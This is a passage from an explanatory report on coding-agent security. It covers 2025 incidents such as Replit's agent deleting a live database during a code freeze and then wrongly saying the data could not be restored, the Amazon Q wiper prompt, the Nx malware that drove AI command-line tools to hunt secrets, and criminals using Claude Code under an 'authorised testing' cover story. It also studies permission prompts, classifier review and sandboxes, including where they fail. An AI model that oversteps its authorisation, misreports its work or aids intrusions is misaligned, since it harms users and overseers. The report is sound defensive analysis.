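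CVE numbers are no better as a measure, because vendors assigned them inconsistently. The schema leak received separate numbers in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie, but none in Copilot, Kiro or Claude Code, where Anthropic added a security warning instead. A CVE count therefore includes this one weakness three times and omits three of the affected products. The flaw that Rehberger reported in Kiro on the day of Kiro's release also has no number.

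Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot appear most often in the table, but this does not mean that they were the least secure. Researchers chose which products to examine, and popular products are attractive targets because their flaws affect more people. Anthropic also runs a vulnerability reporting programme and publishes advisories, which adds to its public record. If a small product has no entries, security researchers may simply not have examined it.

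The finding that every tested product had flaws is more informative. Rehberger and Marzouk worked separately and covered different but overlapping sets of products, so they are unlikely to have picked only the few bad ones by chance. Customers cannot tell from either project which agent was safest. For that, researchers would have to put similar effort into each product and also publish the attacks that failed.

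## What harm had coding agents caused in practice?

By the end of October 2025, the public record of harm from coding agents was short. Agents had deleted data that their users wanted to keep, attackers had inserted malicious code into two widely used developer tools, and a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. Researchers had demonstrated dozens of ways to hijack an agent through text it reads, but neither of the two attacks used one.

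An error is damage that an agent causes by itself and that nobody wanted. In an attack, an outsider uses the agent, or other software on the developer's machine, to harm the developer. Misuse is harm that the agent's user intends. The distinction matters for prevention because a backup or a permission prompt, for example, can limit an error but will not stop a user who wants to cause damage.

| Case in 2025 | Kind | Known loss | Missing control |
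|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July | Error | About 2,400 database records, later recovered | A separate database for live data |
| Gemini CLI, July | Error | All but one of the files the agent moved | A check that the previous step had worked |
| Amazon Q Developer, July | Attack | None confirmed | Tight limits on a build credential |
| Nx, August | Attack | Over 2,000 secrets leaked and 6,700 private repositories exposed | Human approval before a release |
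| Claude Code extortion, August | Misuse | Personal, medical and financial data from several organisations | Earlier detection by the vendor |

### Replit's deleted database

Replit is an online service where people can build and run software with the help of an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using it to build an app. He worked by "vibe coding", which means describing the desired result in conversation and leaving most of the code to the AI. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to SaaStr, the lost data included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

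Lemkin had told the agent repeatedly not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters. But these instructions were only text in the conversation, and nothing in the harness enforced them.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the agent's statement a lie, though it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A model without that information can easily give a wrong answer without intending to conceal anything. News reports also repeated the agent's explanation that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. The agent gave this explanation afterwards, in reply to Lemkin's questions, so it is weak evidence of why it deleted the data.

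The main fault was that the app used a single database for development and live data. SaaStr admits that it had never imagined this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. It also made backups easier to restore, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but pointed out that a planning mode does not enforce a code freeze. Replit's documentation still described the separation in 2026, with the agent's sessions connecting to the development database and the published app using the other.

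### One user's files in Gemini CLI

On 21 July, a few days after the Replit deletion, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* describes how the agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then tried to move Gupta's files there one by one. When the destination folder is missing, a move command can rename the file to the folder's intended name, and the next file moved overwrites it. Only one file survived, and attempts to undo the damage failed.

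This account is less certain than the one about Replit. It comes from Gupta, who posted what appears to be a full log of the session. The database lists one news report and no response from Google. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) blamed a lack of robust error-checking. The log seems to support that, since checking the destination after the first move would have exposed the mistake. It is unclear whether Google changed anything in response.

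### The altered release of Amazon Q Developer

An attacker inserted a prompt into Amazon Q Developer's VS Code extension that directed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Somebody who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a pull request to the extension's public repository on 13 July 2025 and had ended up with administrator credentials. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), Amazon released version 1.84.0 with the prompt in it on 17 July.

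AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attacker's access to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the project's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included it. AWS says that a syntax error kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything.

The attacker told 404 Media that the fault was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater". *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, by the security company Wiz, also identifies a mistake in the command for starting the agent, which could equally have been deliberate or careless. The code also tried to turn off the agent's approval steps, so if it had run, little besides the model's judgement would have protected the user's files.

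The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total gives little indication of how many people received version 1.84.0. AWS revoked the credentials, removed the code, withdrew the version and released 1.85.0. In its first notice, on 23 July, AWS mentioned only an attempted change. In the bulletin, updated two days later, it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension.

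### The theft through Nx

Nx is an open-source tool for building software projects, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install code. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to a flaw in one of the project's CI jobs. The flaw let an outsider run code with the repository's permissions and steal the token that Nx used for publishing.

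The malicious versions were available for four hours. They searched each computer for credentials and posted them in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. This leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, and researchers verified over 2,000 distinct secrets. GitHub removed the repositories, but almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. Attackers used some of these tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. One organisation had more than 700 repositories exposed.

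Malware had long stolen credentials, but this malware also searched the victim's computer for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with approvals turned off and prompted them to list files that might be worth stealing.

The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. Only about half the victims had at least one of the tools, and some copies could not run because they lacked credentials or credit. The models also refused some requests, including almost a quarter of those to Claude. Gemini's default restriction to the workspace blocked almost a quarter of its searches, even though the malware had turned off approvals. In many other cases the agent searched only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The roughly 20,000 files that Wiz examined contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. Ordinary code in the same malware had collected most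 of the valuable data.

Strumpflohner says the critical mistake was letting anyone who gained access to the repository publish a release. The malicious packages lacked the signatures that show where a package came from, but npm did not block unsigned packages. Nx has since stopped using a stored publishing token, and a person now has to approve each release with a second form of authentication. Outside contributors also need approval before their changes can trigger CI jobs.

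The Nx and Amazon Q attackers both reached users through a credential in the project's build or release process. Once they controlled the software, they could start the agent themselves and write the prompt, so they didn't have to hide an instruction in an issue and hope that somebody's agent would read it.

### Extortion with Claude Code

The same week, Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The stolen material included patient records, bank details, social security numbers and documents subject to US arms export controls.

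Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not say how much the victims paid. Claude Code helped with the whole operation, from finding targets to setting the ransom, though Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) later noted that people were still directing the work.

The usual protections for a coding agent depend on its user wanting to avoid harm. In this case the user was a criminal, who could approve every command and choose which machine to run the agent on. The criminal also wrote the instruction file, which presented the work as authorised security testing. The remaining obstacles were refusals by the model, which this cover story was meant to prevent, and Anthropic's monitoring of how customers used its service.

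The monitoring detected the criminal only after they had stolen data. Anthropic then banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details of the attack with partners. It also informed the authorities, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). The company expected such cases to become more common. The victims had no control over Claude Code's settings and had to rely on the security of their own systems.

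### Why were there so few attacks?

Two attacks is a small number compared with the two dozen or more vulnerabilities from the Month of AI Bugs, and neither attack involved planted text. Criminals may not have needed that method yet, or some may have used it without anyone noticing.

Wiz's analysis supports the first explanation. Wiz found nothing in either attack that the attackers could not have done with ordinary code, written and tested in advance. Calling an AI tool made the malware less reliable and probably left a record with the AI company. The analysis also discusses whether the attackers hoped to avoid detection, since security software may not recognise commands that a model writes afresh each time, but its author believes they used AI mainly for the novelty.

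Planted text also reaches fewer people than a malicious package. AWS said that exploiting the issues Rehberger found in Amazon Q required the user to have a chat session open and the agent to access a malicious file. An attacker who could add code to Nx only had to wait for people to install it.

However, Wiz was judging attackers whose code had already reached the victim's machine. Prompt injection is most useful to someone still trying to gain access, perhaps to one particular company. The failure of AI-assisted malware is therefore weak evidence of how attractive injection would be to a spy or a patient thief.

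Victims can miss an attack. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx theft, and the vast majority said they had not known about it, even though the stolen data had been on public GitHub pages. A hijacked agent would be harder to notice, because its actions can look like its normal work. In the Amazon Q case, the altered version had been public for six days when AWS issued its notice, and outside researchers had reported the problem.

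Both explanations are probably partly right. Large, indiscriminate attacks are hard to hide, so their absence suggests that criminals had easier methods. Small thefts could have gone unnoticed, and nobody can estimate their number from the public cases.

Errors are even harder to count, since a developer who restores a deleted folder from a backup has little reason to report the deletion. The Replit deletion became news because Lemkin described it to a large audience on social media. The public learns about misuse mostly from what vendors choose to publish, and Anthropic's reports cover only its own models.

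### What came to light later

Anthropic detected a second major case of misuse in mid-September 2025, but the public did not learn of it until 13 November. Hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic has high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state.

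People made far fewer decisions in this campaign than in the extortion case. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The operators again claimed to be doing legitimate security work, and they split the job into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The agent sometimes reported passwords that did not exist or presented public information as secret, and Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company banned the accounts, notified the victims and expanded its detection.

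Misuse has continued since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, so many probably had little to do with coding agents.

Developers have also kept losing work to errors. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed a developer named Grigorev after a mishap with Claude Code. Grigorev hoped others would learn from it and adopt safeguards. Some developers still let Claude Code act without asking them first, partly to save time.

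## How did permission prompts work, and did users read them?

The main coding agents of October 2025 all asked for approval before some actions. Claude Code and Gemini CLI asked before edits and most commands, while Codex and Cursor let the agent do much more without asking as long as it stayed inside a sandbox. Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests. An experiment and several surveys from 2026 suggest that many people approved requests without reading them, though the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. Vendors have since begun using a second model to make many of these decisions.

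### Allow, ask or refuse

A permission system is a rule that the harness applies before it carries out each tool call, to decide whether to allow the action, ask the user or refuse. In the online shop, the developer might let the agent run the tests, require it to ask before installing a package and forbid it from opening the list of supplier prices.

Two rules can cover the same action, so the harness also needs an order of priority. According to Anthropic's *Identity and Access Management*, as it stood in September 2025, Claude Code's rules to refuse an action overrode rules to ask the user, which overrode rules to allow it. A developer who allowed all commands but required approval for installing packages would still see a prompt for each installation.

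The model does not do this sorting, and Anthropic says that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md do not change what Claude Code allows. The code freeze at Replit was only an instruction of this kind.

### The defaults in October 2025

The table shows what each product did, or in Codex's case recommended at launch, for a user who changed nothing.

| Product | Edits to project files | Commands | Setting with the fewest prompts |
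|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asked | Asked, apart from a few it treated as safe | Bypass permissions |
| Codex, folder under version control | Allowed | Allowed inside the sandbox | Full Access |
| Codex, other folders | Asked | Asked | Full Access |
| Cursor 2.0 on macOS | Allowed | Allowed, in a sandbox unless on the user's allowlist | Run Everything |
| Copilot in VS Code | Allowed, except for sensitive files | Asked, unless the user opted in to automatic approval | Global auto-approve |
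| Gemini CLI | Asked | Asked | YOLO ("you only look once") |

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, released with Claude Code on the web, calls the default "read-only" because the agent needed approval to change anything. Users could also choose a mode that accepted all edits for the session, or a plan mode that let the agent analyse the code but not change it. The developer Freitag examined these permissions in August 2025 and found that Anthropic had made several defaults safer by October.

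In Codex, the sandbox setting determined what the agent's commands could reach, and a separate approval policy determined when Codex had to stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) describes three ready-made combinations. Auto let the agent edit files and run commands in the workspace but required approval for anything outside it or on the network. Read Only required approval for every edit and command, and Full Access removed the prompts and the limits. Users could also make their own combinations, for instance by turning off all prompts but keeping the read-only sandbox for CI jobs in which the agent only had to examine the code.

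Cursor moved towards the same design with version 2.0. *2.0 · Changelog* announced that on macOS, commands outside the user's allowlist would run automatically in a sandbox with no internet access. Some users wanted the old allowlist options back. In *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?*, a post on Cursor's forum, one user refused to approve every test run by hand or to let the agent do whatever it wanted, and threatened to cancel. A reply in *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025) explained that an older terminal setting would restore the options.

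In VS Code, the approval step for sensitive files that GitHub had been testing in August became standard on 11 September. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists system folders, hidden configuration files and anything outside the workspace as needing confirmation by default. That same summer, bulkypanda (2025) proposed Gemini CLI's three modes in a pull request. According to Google's *Core concepts*, the middle mode, Auto-edit, applies file changes automatically but still prompts the user about commands.

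### Folder trust and saved approvals

Teams can share permission settings through a repository. In Claude Code, these shared settings took priority over a user's personal ones, and the folder trust step was meant to give users a chance to refuse them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a trusted repository can no longer turn on auto mode, or the mode that skips permission prompts, for the people who open it.

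Gemini CLI also had folder trust, but Google left it off by default. Google's *Trusted Folders* still described it that way in August 2026. If a user turned it on and declined to trust a folder, the tool ran in a restricted "safe mode".

Folder trust, like Cursor's one-time approval of MCP servers, covers contents that can change later. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, lets users trust a folder for one session or permanently, and GitHub advises choosing the permanent option only if the folder will always be safe. Few developers can be sure of that when other people edit the repository.

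Users could also save their answer to an individual prompt. In Claude Code, "don't ask again" applied to file edits until the session ended, but to a command permanently within that project. A developer who chose it for a command during one task therefore also approved that command for every later task in the project, including those in which the agent would read text from strangers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticises "always allow" options for silently widening what an agent may do.

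Companies could set limits that their developers could not change. Administrators could install a policy file that overrode all other Claude Code settings, and organisations could control the automatic approval of terminal commands in VS Code. OpenAI (2026) says it applies similar limits to its own staff, who must keep Codex in a sandbox.

Every product in the table also had a setting that turned the prompts off. Anthropic put "dangerously" in the name of one such setting. Microsoft observed that people had been turning on global auto-approve "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences", some because they wrongly believed that automatic terminal approval required it. In September 2025, Microsoft added a warning and renamed the setting without carrying over the old value, so everyone who wanted it had to turn it on again. By March 2026, users could turn it on from the chat box,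 and GitHub (2026) suggested combining it with a terminal sandbox.

### Why approving commands by name is fragile

Saved approvals for commands usually matched the program's name, sometimes with the first few words that followed it. Permission to run Python is therefore permission to run any Python code. Even the online shop's test command runs whatever is in the test files, which the agent can edit. If those edits need no approval, permission to run the tests lets the agent run code it has written.

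Commands can also be combined, so approving one might also allow another joined to it. Claude Code recognised the usual ways of joining commands and did not extend approval of the first to the second. But Anthropic warned that rules meant to restrict a network command to one website could fail, because the same request can be written in many ways. It recommended Claude Code's own tool for reading web pages, which checked the site directly.

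A list of forbidden commands is even weaker, because whoever writes it must anticipate every harmful command. Cursor replaced its list with one of permitted commands in July 2025, as Venom reported in *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. Three months later, Cursor chose sandboxing over what its *Agent Sandboxing* calls "extremely granular allowlist functionality".

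Many users saved very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs that can run arbitrary code, such as Python. Anthropic does not make clear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, but broad rules were common either way. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

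A command's name doesn't reliably show what the command will do, which is a problem for people reading prompts as well as for rules that match names. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. The prompts showed the command instead of its effect on the user's files, and a short, routine-looking command could start a script containing anything.

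### Does a 93% approval rate show carelessness?

Approval fatigue means that users pay less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic says this happened within weeks of Claude Code's launch. It had warned of the problem publicly by 20 October 2025, when it introduced a sandbox that had cut prompts by 84% in its own use. It published the 93% figure in 2026.

A high approval rate is evidence of carelessness only if many of the requests deserved refusal. Suppose that a share q of all requests are harmful. A user refuses a share f of the harmless requests, perhaps because they would prefer a different approach, and approves a share m of the harmful ones. The approval rate is then:

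A = (1 − q)(1 − f) + qm

If one request in a hundred is harmful and users refuse 6% of the harmless ones, a user who refuses every harmful request approves 93.1% of all requests, while a user who approves every harmful request approves 94.1%. The 93% figure therefore doesn't show whether users are careful.

By August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic contrasts this with plans, the outlines Claude presents before starting work. Users rejected 39% of those, which shows they were willing to say no to the agent. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does, so some difference would be normal even among people who read everything.

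New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic found that experienced users did so roughly twice as often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that they were still watching. Interrupting works well when an agent is slowly going wrong, but it may come too late to stop a single command that deletes a database. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

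### What people did with dangerous requests

Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

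Anthropic published the result to justify changing its product, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Developers might well be more careful with their own files. But even if they refused three times as often as the testers, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Going by Yan's counts, participants who approved each action individually blocked about 60% of these overreaching actions, while a model that reviewed the actions blocked about 54%. The difference could be due to chance.

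These participants may have noticed so much more because they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which they should have refused, and because the prompts described each action instead of showing a raw command. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions as each action came up, and they then approved many of the requests.

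*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, which is sensible if the prompt makes the risk visible.

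Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful with permission prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who had not (43%). That difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, but it does not show that knowing about the problems made anyone careless.

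Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits in mid-2026, so they cannot give exact percentages for October 2025. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, 13 of 16 participants admitted using "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

### Handing the decision to a second model

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the usual prompts prevented users from starting a large task and walking away, so some developers skipped the checks altogether. Auto mode was meant to be a safer alternative.

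Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harness that allows file reads, searches and edits inside the project without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the action again, reasoning step by step. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed.

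The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence the classifier's decision, and text planted in a web page does not reach the classifier directly. Auto mode also ignores saved rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

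Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one case, a user vaguely asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it started deleting them from the shared repository. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 cases, or about nine, so Anthropic claims that auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

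Most of the paid testers in the experiment were not that careful. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed only six that a tester had stopped. These commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, so they were easier to judge than overeager actions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

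Codex's version, auto-review, is narrower. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewing model checks only requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, such as leaving the sandbox or reaching a blocked website. It blocks the most serious risks and allows other high-risk actions only if the user has given enough authorisation. If the review fails, the action does not run. OpenAI's aim was to keep routine work moving while still stopping riskier actions. Users have to turn auto-review on, and the sandbox still limits everything the reviewer does not see. In Claude Code, auto mode may be the main barrier if the user has not set up a sandbox.

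In July 2026, Trajectory Labs compared the two products in a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the classifier. Auto-review made a larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% under Full Access to 5.83%.

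Other vendors have adopted the idea. Cursor added a reviewing model in June 2026, according to codepipelines' *Cursor Adds Auto-Review Run Mode* (2026), and Mistral offers a mode that runs the calls a classifier labels safe and asks about the rest. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. Independent testers have since reported that automated permission systems miss some actions they should stop, as Yan notes. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems.

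## How did sandboxes on a developer's own machine work?

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files an agent's commands can change and which internet addresses they can reach. By the end of October 2025, Codex ran commands in a sandbox by default on macOS and Linux, and Cursor had started doing so on macOS. Claude Code and Gemini CLI offered sandboxes that users had to turn on. These limits held even if the model issued a harmful command. However, most of the sandboxes let commands read nearly the whole disk, and Claude Code's restricted only some of the agent's actions.

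### Limits that the operating system enforces

To open a file or an internet connection, a program sends a request called a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally checks only whether the user who started the program has permission, and an agent's commands pass that check because they run under the developer's account. A sandbox attaches a second, narrower set of rules to the command. If a request breaks one of these rules, the kernel refuses it and the command gets an error.

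The kernel enforces this limit by checking what a command tries to do, whereas an instruction in CLAUDE.md or a permission prompt relies on the model or the user to judge the command from its text.

Suppose the online shop's agent writes a test that checks a discount but, because of a bug, also deletes the developer's photos. The developer has already approved the test command, so the harness runs it. In a sandbox, the test can check the discount but cannot delete the photos, because they are outside the workspace. Every program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same rules, so the test cannot delete the photos by starting another program either.

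### Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp and bubblewrap

macOS has a built-in sandbox called Seatbelt. The harness starts a command together with a profile, which lists what the command may do with files and the network. Seatbelt was well established before coding agents existed, and Cursor noted that Chrome and Apple's own applications rely on it too.

On Linux, Codex used two kernel features, Landlock to restrict which folders a program could use and seccomp to block network connections by restricting its system calls (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Seccomp could not have done both jobs, because it can block a type of system call but cannot filter those calls by file name.

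Claude Code used bubblewrap on Linux instead. Bubblewrap is a small program that starts a command with a restricted view of the computer. Codex later adopted it too, and *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how it works. Bubblewrap first makes the entire disk read-only, then makes the workspace folders writable again. It can also block all of the command's network connections, including those to other programs on the same computer. In a less strict setting, the command can reach the internet only through a supervised proxy, a program that relays its traffic, and seccomp blocks direct connections. If Codex itself crashes, bubblewrap ends the sandboxed processes too.

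### Installing a package in a sandbox

Suppose the shop's agent tries to install a package that formats receipts by having the harness run npm, the usual installer for JavaScript packages. This routine command involves nearly every rule in a sandbox, because npm downloads files, saves them and may run code that came with them.

npm starts by reading its settings from the developer's home folder, which the sandboxes normally allowed. It then tries to contact the npm registry. In Codex the network was off, so this failed unless the developer approved an exception. Cursor's model could likewise ask to leave the sandbox. With Gemini CLI's default profile, the network was open and the download could go ahead.

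Claude Code sent the command's traffic to a proxy running outside the sandbox. The proxy checked the site's name against a network allowlist, the list of internet addresses sandboxed code may contact. If the registry was not on the list, Claude Code asked the developer, who could refuse the connection, allow it once or allow it permanently.

npm can save the package in the project folder, since that is part of the workspace. But it also keeps copies of its downloads in the home folder, where a sandboxed command normally cannot write. In its 2026 documentation, Anthropic names npm among the tools that may need write access outside the project. It recommends opening the particular folder instead of letting the tool run without a sandbox.

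The package may also contain an install script, which npm runs automatically. The script inherits npm's limits, so in Claude Code's sandbox it could change only the project and contact only approved sites. In Codex, however, if the developer approved the failed command, it ran again outside the sandbox. OpenAI described such commands as running "unsandboxed with full access", so the install script could do anything the developer could, even if the developer thought they were approving only a download.

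Codex users could avoid this by turning on network access for the sandbox in advance. The sandbox still limited file writes, but every command in it could use the network, including one that an attacker had planted.

### The designs of October 2025

| Product | On by default | Where commands could write | What they could read | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Yes, on macOS and Linux | Workspace and temporary folders | No documented limit | Off |
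| Claude Code | No (preview on macOS and Linux) | Working directory | Whole computer, except certain blocked folders | Approved sites, through a proxy |
| Cursor 2.0 | Yes, on macOS for individual paid plans | Workspace and one temporary folder | Whole disk, except files the user had told Cursor to ignore | Off |
| Gemini CLI with Seatbelt | No (macOS only) | Project folder | Most files | On |

OpenAI described Codex's default limits in the system card addendum it published with GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) adds that the workspace included temporary folders as well as the current directory. Cursor made the same exception for temporary folders, which many programs need for short-lived files.

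Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox on 20 October 2025. A copy of the announcement on one of its websites is dated 8 October, but it is evidently an unfinished draft, with a placeholder instead of a link and leftover text from edits. In the finished version, Anthropic introduced Claude Code on the web as released the same day, and Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) dates that release to 20 October. Willison also discussed the announcement as new on 20 October.

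Users turned the sandbox on with a command inside Claude Code. They could then let sandboxed commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic also open-sourced the underlying software, so other developers could inspect it or use it to contain their own agents.

Cursor tested sandboxed terminals in version 1.7 and turned them on by default in 2.0, according to its *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*. The new default did not apply to team and enterprise plans at first. Some models did not support the sandbox, and with those Cursor used its list of approved commands instead. Commands on a user's allowlist also ran outside the sandbox, so users with long allowlists got less protection from it.

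Gemini CLI let users choose from several Seatbelt profiles, some of which turned the network off or sent traffic through a proxy, according to Google's *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI*. Users could instead run the agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own set of files. The container held the project folder but not the rest of the developer's disk, so it hid private files that the default Seatbelt profile left readable. Setting up a container took more work, because users had to build its software image or get one from their organisation.

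Windows users had fewer options. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor had not yet announced a default sandbox for Windows itself, though Gemini CLI's containers could work there.

### Why a sandbox needs both kinds of limit

Anthropic argued that limits on file access and limits on network access each fail without the other. If an agent can use the network freely, an attacker who has hijacked it can send out private files, such as the SSH keys a developer uses to log in to other computers. If the agent can write anywhere, it can alter a file used by a program outside the sandbox, and that program may then run the attacker's code with full network access.

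Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile limited where commands could write, so it could stop an agent from accidentally deleting files in another project. But a hijacked agent could still read a password file and send its contents to any website.

Once their sandboxes were on, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code limited file writes and network access by default. They still let commands read most of the disk, which is safe only if private data can't leave the machine. Each site the user approved made it harder to guarantee that the data would stay there.

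### What 84% fewer prompts meant

Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use, so a developer who would have seen 100 prompts would see about 16. Developers could find the remaining prompts easier to take seriously, because more of them would concern something outside the usual limits.

For example, if one of the original 100 prompts was dangerous and the sandbox removed only harmless ones, the share of dangerous prompts would rise from 1% to about 6%, and the developer would have far less to read.

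The figure measures the drop in permission prompts among Anthropic's own staff, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Anthropic did not publish how many people or prompts the figure covered, or what kinds of work it included. Customers whose projects often needed the network or unusual tools might have seen a smaller drop. Some of the prompts that the sandbox removed were for actions inside the workspace that a careful user might have refused.

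In November 2025, a Cursor user reported in *2.0.73* that the agent, without asking, had tried to undo one change by restoring an old copy of a file, which erased the user's other work on it. A reply on the company's forum called this a bug in which sandbox mode bypassed the user's command allowlist. The sandbox did not protect the file because it was in the workspace, where the agent was free to make changes.

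### Private files that commands could read

Sandboxes left most files readable because commands depend on programs, libraries and settings stored all over the disk. But saved passwords and keys are often in the same home folder as the settings. Anthropic warns that Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read credential files by default.

When a command prints a secret, the harness adds it to the conversation and sends it to the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that a sandbox does not change what the model receives. A hijacked agent might then pass the secret on through a different tool, such as one that reads web pages. In Claude Code, that tool is outside the sandbox and follows permission rules instead.

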